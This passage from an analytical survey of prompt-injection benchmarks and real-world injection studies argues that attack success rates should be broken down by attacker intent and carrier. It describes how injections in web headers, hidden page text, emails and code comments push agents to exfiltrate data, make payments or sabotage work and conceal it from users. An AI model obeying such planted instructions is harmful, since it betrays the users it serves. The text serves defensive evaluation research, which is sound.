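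A single annotator cannot show whether other people would apply the rules in the same way. Damianakis helped write the taxonomy, so he may know what a category is supposed to include even where the written definition is vague, while a newcomer would have only the definition. When Damianakis and the model disagree, there is also no third opinion to suggest which of them is wrong. Two runs of the model on 64 attacks agreed at a micro-F1 of 0.99 for classes, but this doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the model could make the same mistake in both runs.

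### Several annotators, but only for outcomes

Nguyen and colleagues had three annotators label 219 runs to check how well language models judge the outcome of a run. At least two annotators labelled each run, without seeing the models' verdicts. Kappa between annotators was 0.85 on whether the injection had compromised the agent.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for INFUSE's main results, agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of only 0.53. Raw agreement was about 82%, but most of the runs were not compromised, so chance agreement was high. The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people found that the agent had complied. A majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a kappa of 0.92.

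The committee's score is higher than the annotators' score with one another, but this doesn't make the committee a better judge than a person. Its votes were compared with a human consensus, in which individual annotators' mistakes partly cancel out, whereas the 0.85 compares one person with another. The sample is also harder than ordinary runs, because Nguyen and colleagues chose 100 of the 219 from cases on which the three models had disagreed, so the single judge would probably do better on a random sample. But a benchmark that carefully labels the intent and carrier of every case can still report the wrong success rate if one weak model judges the outcomes.

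None of these three studies reports how often people agree on an attack's intent or its carrier, so the 90% in the worked example is an assumption. Real agreement on either axis could be higher or lower.

A small study could measure how often labelers agree. Two people who had not written the categories could label the same 200 attacks using the same written rules, then report raw agreement and kappa for intent, for carrier and for the pair. If they agreed on 90% of the intents, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, as long as the 200 attacks were not variations on a few goals.

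## What benchmarks contain and what attackers do

Once every case has labels for intent and carrier, a tester can arrange a benchmark as a table, with intents in rows and carriers in columns, and see which cells contain attacks. Many cells are empty because most benchmark designers had other priorities, such as realistic user tasks or a large number of attacks. Collections of attacks from real websites also have gaps, which depend on where the researchers looked and what their software could recognise.

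### Six test designs

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, which varies the application, the attack and the attack's position in the content. Its five applications are summarising news articles and answering questions about emails, news articles from the web, tables and code. There are 30 types of attack for text and 20 for code, with five instructions for each type. Half of the types are for training defences and half for testing. The test set for web questions combines 100 articles, 75 instructions and 3 positions to make 22,500 prompts. Damianakis and Psounis describe the instructions as plain commands, so the attacks' construction hardly varies.

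The same 75 test instructions appear in all four text applications, so readers can compare how often they succeed in each. With GPT-4, they succeeded 15.2% of the time in emails and 34.7% of the time in tables. The code application uses a separate set of attacks, which either gather information or change the user's system or data. These succeeded 28.6% of the time with GPT-4, but Yi and colleagues decline to compare that rate with the others because the attacks are different.

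Two applications can also share a carrier. The web questions and the summaries both use news articles, yet GPT-4's rates were 27.9% for the web questions and 39.2% for the summaries. Yi and colleagues suggest that the layout of the prompt may explain the difference, because the user's question comes after the article in the web questions, while no user instruction follows it in the summaries. Labeling the two applications as separate carriers, "web page" and "document", could therefore make an effect of the prompt look like an effect of the carrier.

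InjecAgent pairs every attacker instruction with every user task. The task determines which tool returns the instruction, so each instruction arrives through every tool that the tasks use. The cases have intent labels but no carrier labels, which a tester would have to derive from the tools.

AgentDojo combines attacker goals with user tasks only within each of its four environments, or suites, so a banking goal never arrives in a Slack message. The carrier depends on what the task makes the agent read. The 92% attack success rate in the Slack suite is therefore not enough by itself to establish that placement matters, because that suite also has different goals, tasks and tools.

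WASP tests agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. According to Chang and colleagues, it combines user tasks with attacker goals, and one of its templates puts the main instruction in the page's code, where the user can't see it. Testers could compare this template with one whose instruction is visible, but they should first check that the two differ only in where the instruction is placed, because templates can also differ in wording.

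LLMail-Inject has 208,095 attacks in four scenarios, all against the same email assistant. Its size makes it a rich source for studying how attacks are worded, but it cannot show whether an instruction is more dangerous in an email than in a web page, because email is always the main carrier.

Of the six benchmarks, only b3, from the security company Lakera, was designed with separate labels for intent and carrier. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from ten "threat snapshots". A snapshot captures an agent at a single step and specifies the full text about to reach the model, where the attack goes in, and how to score the output. Players of an online game wrote 194,331 unique attacks against these snapshots. Each snapshot comes in three versions, which differ in the system prompt, the amount of harmless context and whether a second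 call to the model checks for attacks.

Each snapshot has a vector label (direct or indirect) and one of six objective labels: data exfiltration, content injection, manipulation of decisions and behaviour, denial of service, compromise of systems and tools, or bypass of content policies. The vector is much coarser than a carrier label, since websites, documents, local files and tool definitions all count as indirect. The labels allow twelve combinations, so ten snapshots leave at least two without a snapshot. When a combination has only one snapshot, it is impossible to tell whether a result is due to the attacker's objective or the particular application.

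Bazinska and colleagues also use a second scheme with six task types, such as "indirect tool invocation". Each type combines how an attack is delivered with the part of the model's output it affects, so comparing models by task type again partly merges the two properties.

| Benchmark | Intents | Carriers | Labels | Crossed or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Altered answers and other targeted outcomes in text; gathering information and changing systems in code | Emails, news articles, tables, code | Attack type labelled, carrier implied by the application | Crossed within text, tied between text and code |
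| InjecAgent | Disclosure and unauthorised actions | Results of the tools in 17 user tasks | Intent labelled, carrier implied by the tool | Crossed |
| AgentDojo | Mainly disclosure and unauthorised actions | Whatever the user's task makes the agent read | Both implied by the goal and the task | Crossed within a suite, tied between suites |
| WASP | Actions on websites | Web pages, with visible or hidden text | Both implied by the goal and the template | Only one family of carriers |
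| LLMail-Inject | Set by four scenarios | Email | Intent implied by the scenario, carrier constant | Only one carrier |
| b3 | Six objectives | Direct input and several indirect sources | Both labelled, the vector only as direct or indirect | At most 10 of 12 combinations |

### When intent and carrier are tied

Suppose a benchmark has 100 disclosure attacks, all in emails, and 100 attacks that sabotage a program, all in code comments. The disclosure attacks succeed 40% of the time and the sabotage attacks 10%. The model could be better at resisting sabotage than disclosure, or it could be more careful with code comments than with emails, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

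In the simplest model, each property adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points:

observed difference = effect of intent + effect of carrier

The benchmark gives only the total difference, which is 30 points. The intent could account for all 30, or the carrier could. The intent could also account for 50 while emails lower the rate by 20. Running 10,000 attacks of each kind would measure the total more precisely, but would not show how much of it comes from the intent and how much from the carrier.

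A third group of attacks can separate the effect of the carrier from the effect of the goal. Suppose 40% of disclosure attacks in emails succeed, and 10% of sabotage attacks in code comments do. If the tester moves the disclosure attacks into code comments and 35% succeed, the change of carrier has lowered their success rate by 5 points. The other 25 points are the difference between disclosure and sabotage in the same carrier. To check whether the carrier makes the same difference for both goals, the tester also needs a fourth group, sabotage attacks in emails.

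Tied designs can also mislead people who choose defences. Suppose a developer adds a filter that removes comments from code before the model reads it. The success rate for sabotage drops to zero, while the rate for disclosure stays at 40%. A report that groups results by intent would make the filter look like a defence against sabotage, although it removes comments regardless of what they ask for. An attacker could get past it by putting the same instruction in a README file.

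Some ties between carrier and intent are unavoidable because not every combination makes sense. Bazinska and colleagues recommend that a team analysing its own agent list the possible vectors and objectives, then build a snapshot for each compatible pair. An agent without long-term memory, for instance, needs no cases in which the attacker wants to change that memory. Readers of published results can't tell whether the designers ruled out a missing combination or overlooked it unless the designers say so.

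### Gaps that remain across nine benchmarks

Combining several benchmarks fills some of the gaps. Chang and colleagues measured how many gaps remain across nine benchmarks. These include AgentDojo, WASP, LLMail-Inject and specialised tests such as StepJack, which splits an attack over several pieces of content, and DualView, which covers injections that reach the agent through trusted sources.

The comparison takes Chang and colleagues' nine binary properties two at a time. For visibility and conditionality, for example, an attack can be visible or hidden and conditional or unconditional, which gives four combinations. Nine properties form 36 pairs, so there are 144 combinations in all. Nineteen of the combinations (13.2%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks.

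Most of the gaps are among the less common categories. For each property, Chang and colleagues mark one category that takes extra work to build or needs extra capabilities in the system, such as "hidden", "conditional" or "agent modifying". Of the 36 pairs of these categories, 15 (41.7%) are untested, compared with 4 of the other 108 pairs. Most benchmarks mostly contain visible, unconditional instructions in a single piece of content, and the less common categories appear mainly in benchmarks designed to study them.

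Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Combinations with encoded text need little work because software can encode existing attacks without changing the user's task or the attacker's goal. Attacks that change the agent's memory take more work because they need a test environment with a memory, and usually a later session in which the change can have an effect.

The figure of 19 may understate what remains untested, because a combination counts as covered if it occurs in any benchmark, even with too few cases to give a useful success rate. It may also be too high, because Chang and colleagues labelled LLMail-Inject by scenario, and some of its attacks may contain encodings or conditions that the labels do not record. A different set of nine benchmarks would also give a different number.

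The study also does not count missing combinations of intent and carrier. Its properties include visibility but not the form of the content, so instructions in an HTML comment and in white text in a PDF both count as "hidden". Chang and colleagues mention the carrier's modality (text, image or audio) as a possible addition for agents that handle more than text. To repeat their count by intent and carrier, someone would first have to label all nine benchmarks for both.

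### Injections on public websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude things like tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million.

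Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find servers that the archive misses. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They then grouped similar injections and worked out from the text what each group was meant to achieve and which kind of AI system it addressed.

More than half of the injections (8,894) were designed to disrupt or degrade an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Some were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text (4,093), reveal whether a visitor was an AI (3,096), or manipulate reputations (1,521), for example by having the AI recommend a product or cite a page as authoritative. Only 13 were meant to extract data. In 2,632 cases, the injection was plainly meant to override the AI's instructions, but its purpose was unclear. Some injections had several objectives,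 so the counts add up to more than the total.

Crawlers and data scrapers were the main targets, followed by AI search systems. Fewer injections targeted customer-support agents, hiring software and agents that carry out tasks such as filling in forms. The few attempts to extract data mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to internal systems.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in content such as job advertisements on a larger platform, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. Attacks like the GitHub one, in which a stranger filed an issue in someone else's repository, were rare in this sample.

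The most common carrier was HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page. They held about 51% of the injections, but none of the six benchmarks gives them their own category. Another 30% were in ordinary HTML elements, 13% in structured data (descriptions of the page for search engines), 4% in comments and 1% in page metadata such as titles. Of all the injections, 87% were invisible to a human visitor. Only 236 were still visible when Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in January 2026, although some others had disappeared by then.

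Repetition strongly affects these totals, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. One site had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send users to another address, whereas 2,141 injections protecting personal information were spread over 1,501 hosts. The two problems are similar in size by number of injections, but the second appears on more than a thousand times as many hosts.

Intent and carrier can be tied in real attacks too. One template, which tells the AI to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, occurs 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. A header field called X-LLM contains 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. Because the counts nearly match, these are probably almost all the same injections, perhaps from one widely used piece of software. If so, no one could tell from these data whether that header or that goal makes an attack more effective, because the two almost always occur together,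 as in a tied benchmark.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They chose 100 injections with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four representations. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structural snapshot of the page and 0.2% with the server's raw response. The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some pages were too long for the model, which caused errors in 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs. Only the raw response includes headers, so any header injections in the sample could not have reached the models in the other three representations.

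### What a crawler and a phrase search can find

A public crawler cannot read inboxes, private repositories or most pages that require a login. Disclosure attacks may be much more common there, because there is more to steal. A site can also hide an injection from the crawler by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents. The 13 attempts to extract data are therefore evidence about public pages, but only weak evidence about what a mailbox assistant would encounter.

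The search phrases limit the results in another way. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections try to replace the AI's current task outright, but many of their search phrases were commands to ignore earlier instructions, so the search was bound to favour such attacks. It would miss a polite note asking for a different total on an invoice, most encoded text, instructions in images, and many instructions in languages other than English. Khodayari and colleagues present their counts as a lower bound.

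Adding data from Censys and Shodan to the Common Crawl sample raised the share of injections in headers from about 45% to 51%. Common Crawl contributed 12,075 of the injections but only 285 of the hosts, while Censys contributed 1,700 hosts. The Common Crawl sample is the better guide to how common header injections are on crawled pages, because Khodayari and colleagues queried Censys and Shodan specifically for servers that contained injection phrases.

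Two companies published similar searches in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google examined a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages per month. It concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums and excluded social media. The security company Forcepoint searched public websites for live attacks, using patterns such as text addressed to language models.

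Google and Forcepoint both found harmless injections as well as malicious ones. Google's harmless examples included pranks, such as making the AI write like a bird, and suggestions that users check facts for themselves. Its malicious examples included manipulation of search results, attempts to steal access keys, and instructions to delete the user's files. Forcepoint found a page with complete details for a PayPal payment, intended for agents that can spend money. Another page had instructions in a metadata tag meant to send payments to a donation link. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains.

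Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security gives no starting number, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google's report contains no estimate of how common injections are, so the increase could amount to dozens of pages or thousands. But accounts of Forcepoint's cases show that some people are already trying to make agents pay them, an intent that hardly appears in Khodayari and colleagues' results.

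### Injections that a browser agent encountered

For BrowseSafe++, the benchmark that presents each attacked page in four views, Chen and colleagues started their search with pages that a deployed browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. These include shared documents and webmail, which a public crawler would mostly miss.

A classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and a search for 25 text patterns supplied up to 3,000 more pages per day. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 1,092,957 candidate pages. Three language models each judged every page twice, and a page was kept if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. This left 58,036 pages (5.3%). Rewriting to protect privacy, checks of the four views and a final review reduced the set to 32,187 pages.

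Each of these became a pair of pages, one with the original injection and one without it. Chen and colleagues added 6,488 pairs with injections from their earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe, for a total of 38,675. Every attacked page is labeled with one of six goals, which are close to intent, and one of 18 placements, which are close to carrier. BrowseSafe++ is unusual in labeling the two separately.

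Three placements hold 76% of the benchmark's injections: ordinary paragraphs (11,105), blocks of user-generated content (9,960) and the text of shared documents (8,432). Emails and other messages account for 3,654, code-hosting pages for 1,650 and the label "HTML comment" for 246. The list of placements also mixes properties that a carrier chain would keep separate. "Hidden text" describes visibility, "long-document tail" describes a position, and "mail/message body" describes a channel, so an instruction in white text at the end of a long email could fit all three labels.

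Some placement labels may no longer describe the finished page, because Chen and colleagues moved injections that did not appear in all four views. Injections in HTML comments do not appear in all four, so the 246 labels probably record, at least in part, the injections' original positions. A tester who wants to know how a model handles comments would need to inspect the pages first.

Chen and colleagues also assigned each injection one of 24 attack types, which mostly describe how the injection persuades the agent. Types, placements and goals could form 2,592 combinations, of which 614 (24%) occur among 30,552 distinct injections from real sites. Many of the others may make no sense or be useless to an attacker. The cumulative number of combinations found rose in every quarter, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks are becoming more diverse.

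That conclusion is doubtful, because a cumulative total can only rise, and a larger sample will contain more of the rare combinations even if attackers change nothing. New combinations also became less frequent, falling from about 21 per 1,000 distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to about 10 in the first half of 2026 and 5 in the third quarter.

### Two different pictures of attackers

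The table matches the goals in the two collections to the five intents. The matches are approximate, and an injection from the web search can appear in more than one row.

| Intent | Closest category in Khodayari and colleagues | Closest category in BrowseSafe++ |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Data exfiltration, 13 (0.1%) | Exfiltration, 6,887 (17.8%) |
| Unauthorised action | Command injection, 157 (1.0%) | Unauthorised action, 16,707 (43.2%) |
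| Falsified answer | Reputation manipulation, 1,521 (9.9%) | Misinformation, 1,209 (3.1%) |
| Lasting change to the agent | No clear equivalent | Persistence, 734 (1.9%) |
| Disruption | Nonsense output, 8,469 (55.0%) | Task disruption, 12,995 (33.6%) |
| None of the five | Data protection, 4,093; identifying AI visitors, 3,096; unclear purpose, 2,632 | Propagation, 143 (0.4%) |

Exfiltration attacks are far more common in BrowseSafe++ than in the web search, and the older BrowseSafe injections cannot explain the difference. Even if all 6,488 of those were exfiltration attacks, 399 would remain among the 32,187 from real sites. That is 1.2%, more than ten times the share in the web search.

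The locations probably explain much of the difference. People who want to steal data have reason to plant instructions in the documents and messages that agents handle for users, whereas site operators who want to deter scrapers put them in HTTP headers, which are not among the 18 placements in BrowseSafe++. The labelling rules may also contribute. Neither collection's categories match the five intents exactly, and a vague command to abandon the user's task could count as disruption in one and as an override with no clear purpose in the other.

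The two collections also differ in visibility. Most injections in the web search were invisible to people, while most in BrowseSafe++ were in ordinary page content. Again, the methods made these results more likely, because Khodayari and colleagues searched headers and source code directly, while Chen and colleagues required every injection to appear in a screenshot. Neither figure reliably estimates how often attackers hide their instructions from users.

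Some of the injections in BrowseSafe++ may also come from people testing agents rather than attackers. Chen and colleagues found injections in the style of InjecAgent on real sites, which suggests that someone had copied or imitated a published benchmark. When they replayed injections from BrowseSafe++ unchanged against seven agents, the injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks. A large collection of real injections can therefore be an easy test for current agents, even if it has a more realistic mix of goals and placements than a designed benchmark.

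Both collections start from injections that software can recognise, by their phrases or with a classifier. The near-target attacks that Gong and colleagues studied are designed to resemble legitimate parts of the user's task. If an outsider's email contained a false invoice total worded as a routine correction, a phrase search would probably miss it, and a classifier without access to the real total might too. The small number of falsified answers in either collection is therefore weak evidence that attackers rarely attempt them.

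## Why one success rate is not enough

An overall attack success rate is an average over the attacks that the testers happened to run. The argument against relying on it has four premises:

1. Success rates differ between intents.
2. Success rates differ between carriers.
3. The difference between two intents depends on the carrier.
4. Tests and deployments contain different mixtures of intents and carriers.

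If all four are true, a developer can't tell from a benchmark's overall rate how often attacks would succeed against their own product. The difference in mixtures is easy to establish. For example, exfiltration was a far more common goal in BrowseSafe++ than among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public websites.

Comparing overall success rates can mislead when the mix of attacks differs and success varies with intent or carrier. If intent and carrier also interact, testers need both labels on each case, because separate breakdowns by intent and by carrier would not show the interaction.

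### How a safer system can score worse

Suppose two teams test different assistants, X and Y, on attacks carried in emails and code comments. X is safer than Y with both carriers, but X's team used mostly code comments and Y's team used mostly emails.

| System | Success rate in emails | Success rate in code comments | Test mixture (emails / code comments) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 40% | 20% / 80% | 33% |
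| Y | 10% | 50% | 80% / 20% | 18% |

X's overall rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%, and Y's is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. A buyer who saw only these two numbers would choose Y. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Running more attacks in the same proportions would not remove it.

Testing both systems on the same attacks would show which is better. X would score 12% on Y's mixture, and Y would score 42% on X's mixture. X does better on any shared mixture because it does better on both carriers.

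When each of two systems is better on a different carrier, a shared benchmark is not enough, because which system is safer depends on what the buyer's assistant reads. If Y failed on only 30% of code-comment attacks, it would have a lower failure rate than X on the mixture with mostly code comments (26% against 33%) and a higher one on the mixture with mostly emails (14% against 12%).

### When both breakdowns look the same

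Now suppose the testers also label intents and run equal numbers of attacks for each of the four combinations of intent and carrier. System A blocks every disclosure attack sent by email but fails on 40% of those in code comments. It fails on 40% of emailed attacks that try to sabotage a program but blocks all of those in code comments. System B fails on 20% of attacks in every combination.

| | Email | Code comment | Rate for the intent |
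|---|---|---|---|
| System A, disclosure | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| System A, sabotage | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| System B, disclosure | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| System B, sabotage | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both systems also have a rate of 20% in emails and in code comments. A and B would therefore look identical in a report that gave only the rate for each intent over all carriers and the rate for each carrier over all intents (the marginal rates).

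In use they could behave very differently. If attackers send all their disclosure attacks by email and all their sabotage attacks in code comments, none will succeed against A. If attackers swap the carriers, 40% will. In both situations, half of the attacks aim at disclosure and half arrive by email, so even knowing those two shares exactly would not help the developer.

The marginal rates would be enough if intent and carrier each added a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose that 5% of emailed disclosure attacks succeed, that a change to sabotage always adds 10 points, and that a change to code comments always adds 20. The four rates are then 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%. From a test with equal cells, anyone can recover each of them from the averages:

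rate in a cell = rate for the intent + rate for the carrier − overall rate

The formula gives the correct rate for sabotage in code comments (25% + 30% − 20% = 35%), but for System A it gives 20% in all four cells, which is wrong for each of them. The need for a crossed table therefore depends on whether real systems are more like System A or the additive example.

### Adapting a result to a deployment

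With a rate for each cell, a developer can estimate the overall rate for a different mixture of attacks:

R = Σ w(i, c) × r(i, c)

Here r(i, c) is the measured success rate for intent i in carrier c, and w(i, c) is the share of the deployment's attacks with that combination. The sum runs over all cells, and the shares must add up to 1. If 90% of the attacks on a company's assistant arrive by email and 10% in code comments, System X would have an expected rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, far below the 33% from its test.

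The weights are shares of attacks, not of everything the assistant reads. A mailbox with 10,000 harmless emails and three injected ones counts as three attacks. Few developers know these shares, but they can try several plausible mixtures and see whether their decision changes. X beats Y on every mixture, so the choice between them does not depend on the shares. For System A, the overall success rate could be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on the mixture.

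Reweighting also assumes that each cell's success rate stays the same outside the test. The rate may change, because attacks in the same cell can differ in wording, user task and the software around the model.

### What INFUSE measured

INFUSE, published in October 2026, records more about intent and carrier than most benchmarks do. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 tasks for terminal agents, such as fixing bugs and writing documentation. Their 56 attacks fall into five threat categories: data exfiltration (11 attacks), unauthorised data manipulation (13), privilege escalation (12), system corruption or safety bypass (10) and supply chain attacks (10). Running every attack on every task with all 19 models would take 42,560 runs. The total without defences was 26,220, which is lower partly because each attack needs a task with a suitable place to plant it.

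Averaged over the models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to the language-model judge. The rate by model ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. However, a cost limit cut Sonnet's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading its low rate as robustness. The user's task made a similar difference. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time during an image-processing task and 51.6% during a technical-writing task. Even within the security category, two tasks had rates of 8.5% and 49.1%.

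The evidence on intent and carrier is much weaker. The success rates for the five threat categories appear only in a chart, and they would be hard to interpret anyway because different attacks ran on different tasks. The software records which of 12 content types carried each instruction to the agent, but the paper reports no success rate for any type. The runs have been released, so other researchers could calculate a success rate for each combination of intent and carrier.

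INFUSE shows how much the choice of cases can change an overall success rate. To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues used 20 of the attacks on up to ten tasks where agents were most vulnerable. Without defences, the attacks in this subset succeeded 58.2% of the time. The average for the same five models on the full benchmark is about 25%, so this selection more than doubled the rate.

With the intent labels, a reader can also see that none of the 20 attacks in the subset used to test defences involves data exfiltration. The most effective of the five main defences, a prompt that tells the agent to ignore instructions in anything it reads, reduced the attack success rate on this subset from 58.2% to 14.3%. A developer who worries mainly about stolen credentials would learn little from that result, and couldn't know this without the labels.

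Nguyen and colleagues also replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, because results vary by chance between runs. But the drop is large enough that a developer should measure the success rate for each combination of intent and carrier on the complete product, rather than reuse rates from a test of the same model in other software.

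### A competition with 41 scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants wrote their own attacks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final answer. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%.

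The scenarios cover three settings. In tool use, the instruction appeared in a field such as a message or a product review. In coding, it appeared in places like comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. In computer use, where the agent reads the screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, it appeared in parts of a page such as sidebars and advertisements.

| Setting | Scenarios | Success rate, all models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
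|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | Not given in the text | Not given in the text |

Tool use was the most vulnerable setting overall, but both models in the table were more vulnerable in computer use. Dziemian and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5 as the only exception to the general order, but Gemini is also an exception according to their numbers. A team choosing a model for computer use should therefore not rely on the ranking of settings or on any model's overall rate.

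Results also differ greatly between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but attackers still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results. They never succeeded in the other 24. Attackers made more than 300 attempts per scenario on average, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain all 24. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in every scenario.

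The competition's results don't separate the effect of intent from that of carrier, because each scenario fixes one place for the instruction and one harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. As in the tied benchmarks, both change from one scenario to the next. The settings also differ in realism. The coding scenarios started from transcripts of real coding agents, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may resemble the models' safety training. Participants could also choose what to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. The competition is good evidence that a model's attack success rate varies between situations, but not that any particular label explains the variation.

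### What developers report

Some developers break down their own results in system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card has separate sections on prompt injection in tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, but none of their headings refers to an attacker's goal.

Other developers reported less in the documents VentureBeat compared in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered the same four settings, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for attacks through connectors to outside services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta's evaluation used AgentDojo.

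Attack success rates can differ so much between settings that an average would misrepresent each one. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, without extra safeguards. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%.

The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% over 200 attempts also suggests that the test scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of scenarios would have been broken by the 20th attempt. If 78.6% is the share of scenarios broken at least once, more than a fifth were never broken. Labels for intent and carrier might explain which scenarios resisted, but VentureBeat reports only the averages.

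Safeguards complicate the comparison further. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results for three models in two settings:

| Model | Computer use, one attempt, extended thinking | Browser use, no safeguards | Browser use, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
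| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |

For Opus 4.6, the safeguards cut successful browser attacks by more than 90%. In the graphical interface, according to VentureBeat, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The tests count attempts differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but developers should not assume a safeguard works equally well everywhere the agent reads content.

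More recent models have much lower rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resists injections better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, while 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan. Both rates are low, but a reader who saw only the browser result might conclude that the problem had been solved.

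These breakdowns are all by setting, which is broader than a carrier. "Browser use", for example, includes visible paragraphs, comments in the page's code and text in images. The attacks probably also differ between settings, so the results do not show that the setting alone caused the differences.

### Forty rewritten attacks

Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo attacks without changing the carrier. They drew one attack at random for each of the 40 user tasks in the workspace. GPT-5.6 Terra then made the attacks conditional, on-topic and content-only, and could edit both the injected text and the user's task. An automated check accepted 35 of the rewritten cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

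| Configuration | Original cases | Rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no defence | 0% | 17.5% |
| Luna with CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% |
| Luna with MELON | 0% | 20% |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector | 0% | 7.5% |
| Luna with PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0% | 17.5% |

All six configurations look equally secure on the original cases. They differ on the rewritten cases, although some differences are tiny. MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, let through eight attacks, one more than Luna with no defence. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads untrusted data, let through one attack, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

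With seven successes in 40, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 32%. The evidence for a change from zero is stronger, because all seven cases that changed went from failure to success. If rewriting had no effect on success, all seven would change in the same direction less than 2% of the time.

The result supports the point that a success rate for one set of attacks may not hold for another. It provides no evidence about carriers, because Chang and colleagues deliberately left the delivery mechanism unchanged, and it does not isolate the effect of intent. It also shows a limit of the two labels. Two disclosure attacks in emails belong to the same cell even if only one depends on a condition, so a low rate for the cell may hide the kind of weakness that Chang and colleagues found.

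### Do intent and carrier interact?

The premise that intent and carrier interact has the least direct evidence of the four. INFUSE, the competition and the system cards do not report how often the same goals succeed in each of several carriers. BIPIA and InjecAgent cross attacks with applications or tools, so their data could test this premise, but mostly for older models.

There is still strong reason to expect some interaction between intent and carrier. If a system removes a carrier before the model reads it, every attack in that carrier fails, whatever its goal. Suppose a mail tool deletes HTML comments, and that in visible email text, disclosure attacks succeed 40% of the time and attacks seeking a false total succeed 10% of the time. The two success rates differ by 30 points in visible text but by zero in comments, so adding a fixed effect for intent to a fixed effect for carrier cannot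 reproduce them.

Interactions between intent and carrier are more speculative when the carrier does reach the model. A command to restart a server looks normal in an error log but odd in a birthday invitation, whereas a corrected total looks normal in an invoice. The near-target results of Gong and colleagues suggest that models more readily follow instructions that seem to belong to the task. If the same is true of instructions that suit their carrier, some combinations of intent and carrier should succeed more often than the marginal rates predict. Testing this would require placing identically worded instructions in suitable and unsuitable carriers while keeping the user task the same.

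Until such tests exist, the argument for labelling every test case by both intent and carrier is stronger than the argument for any particular pattern in the table. With both labels, testers can measure the interaction, which they can't do from marginal rates alone, and they can still calculate the marginal rates if the interaction turns out to be small.

### Construction as the better label

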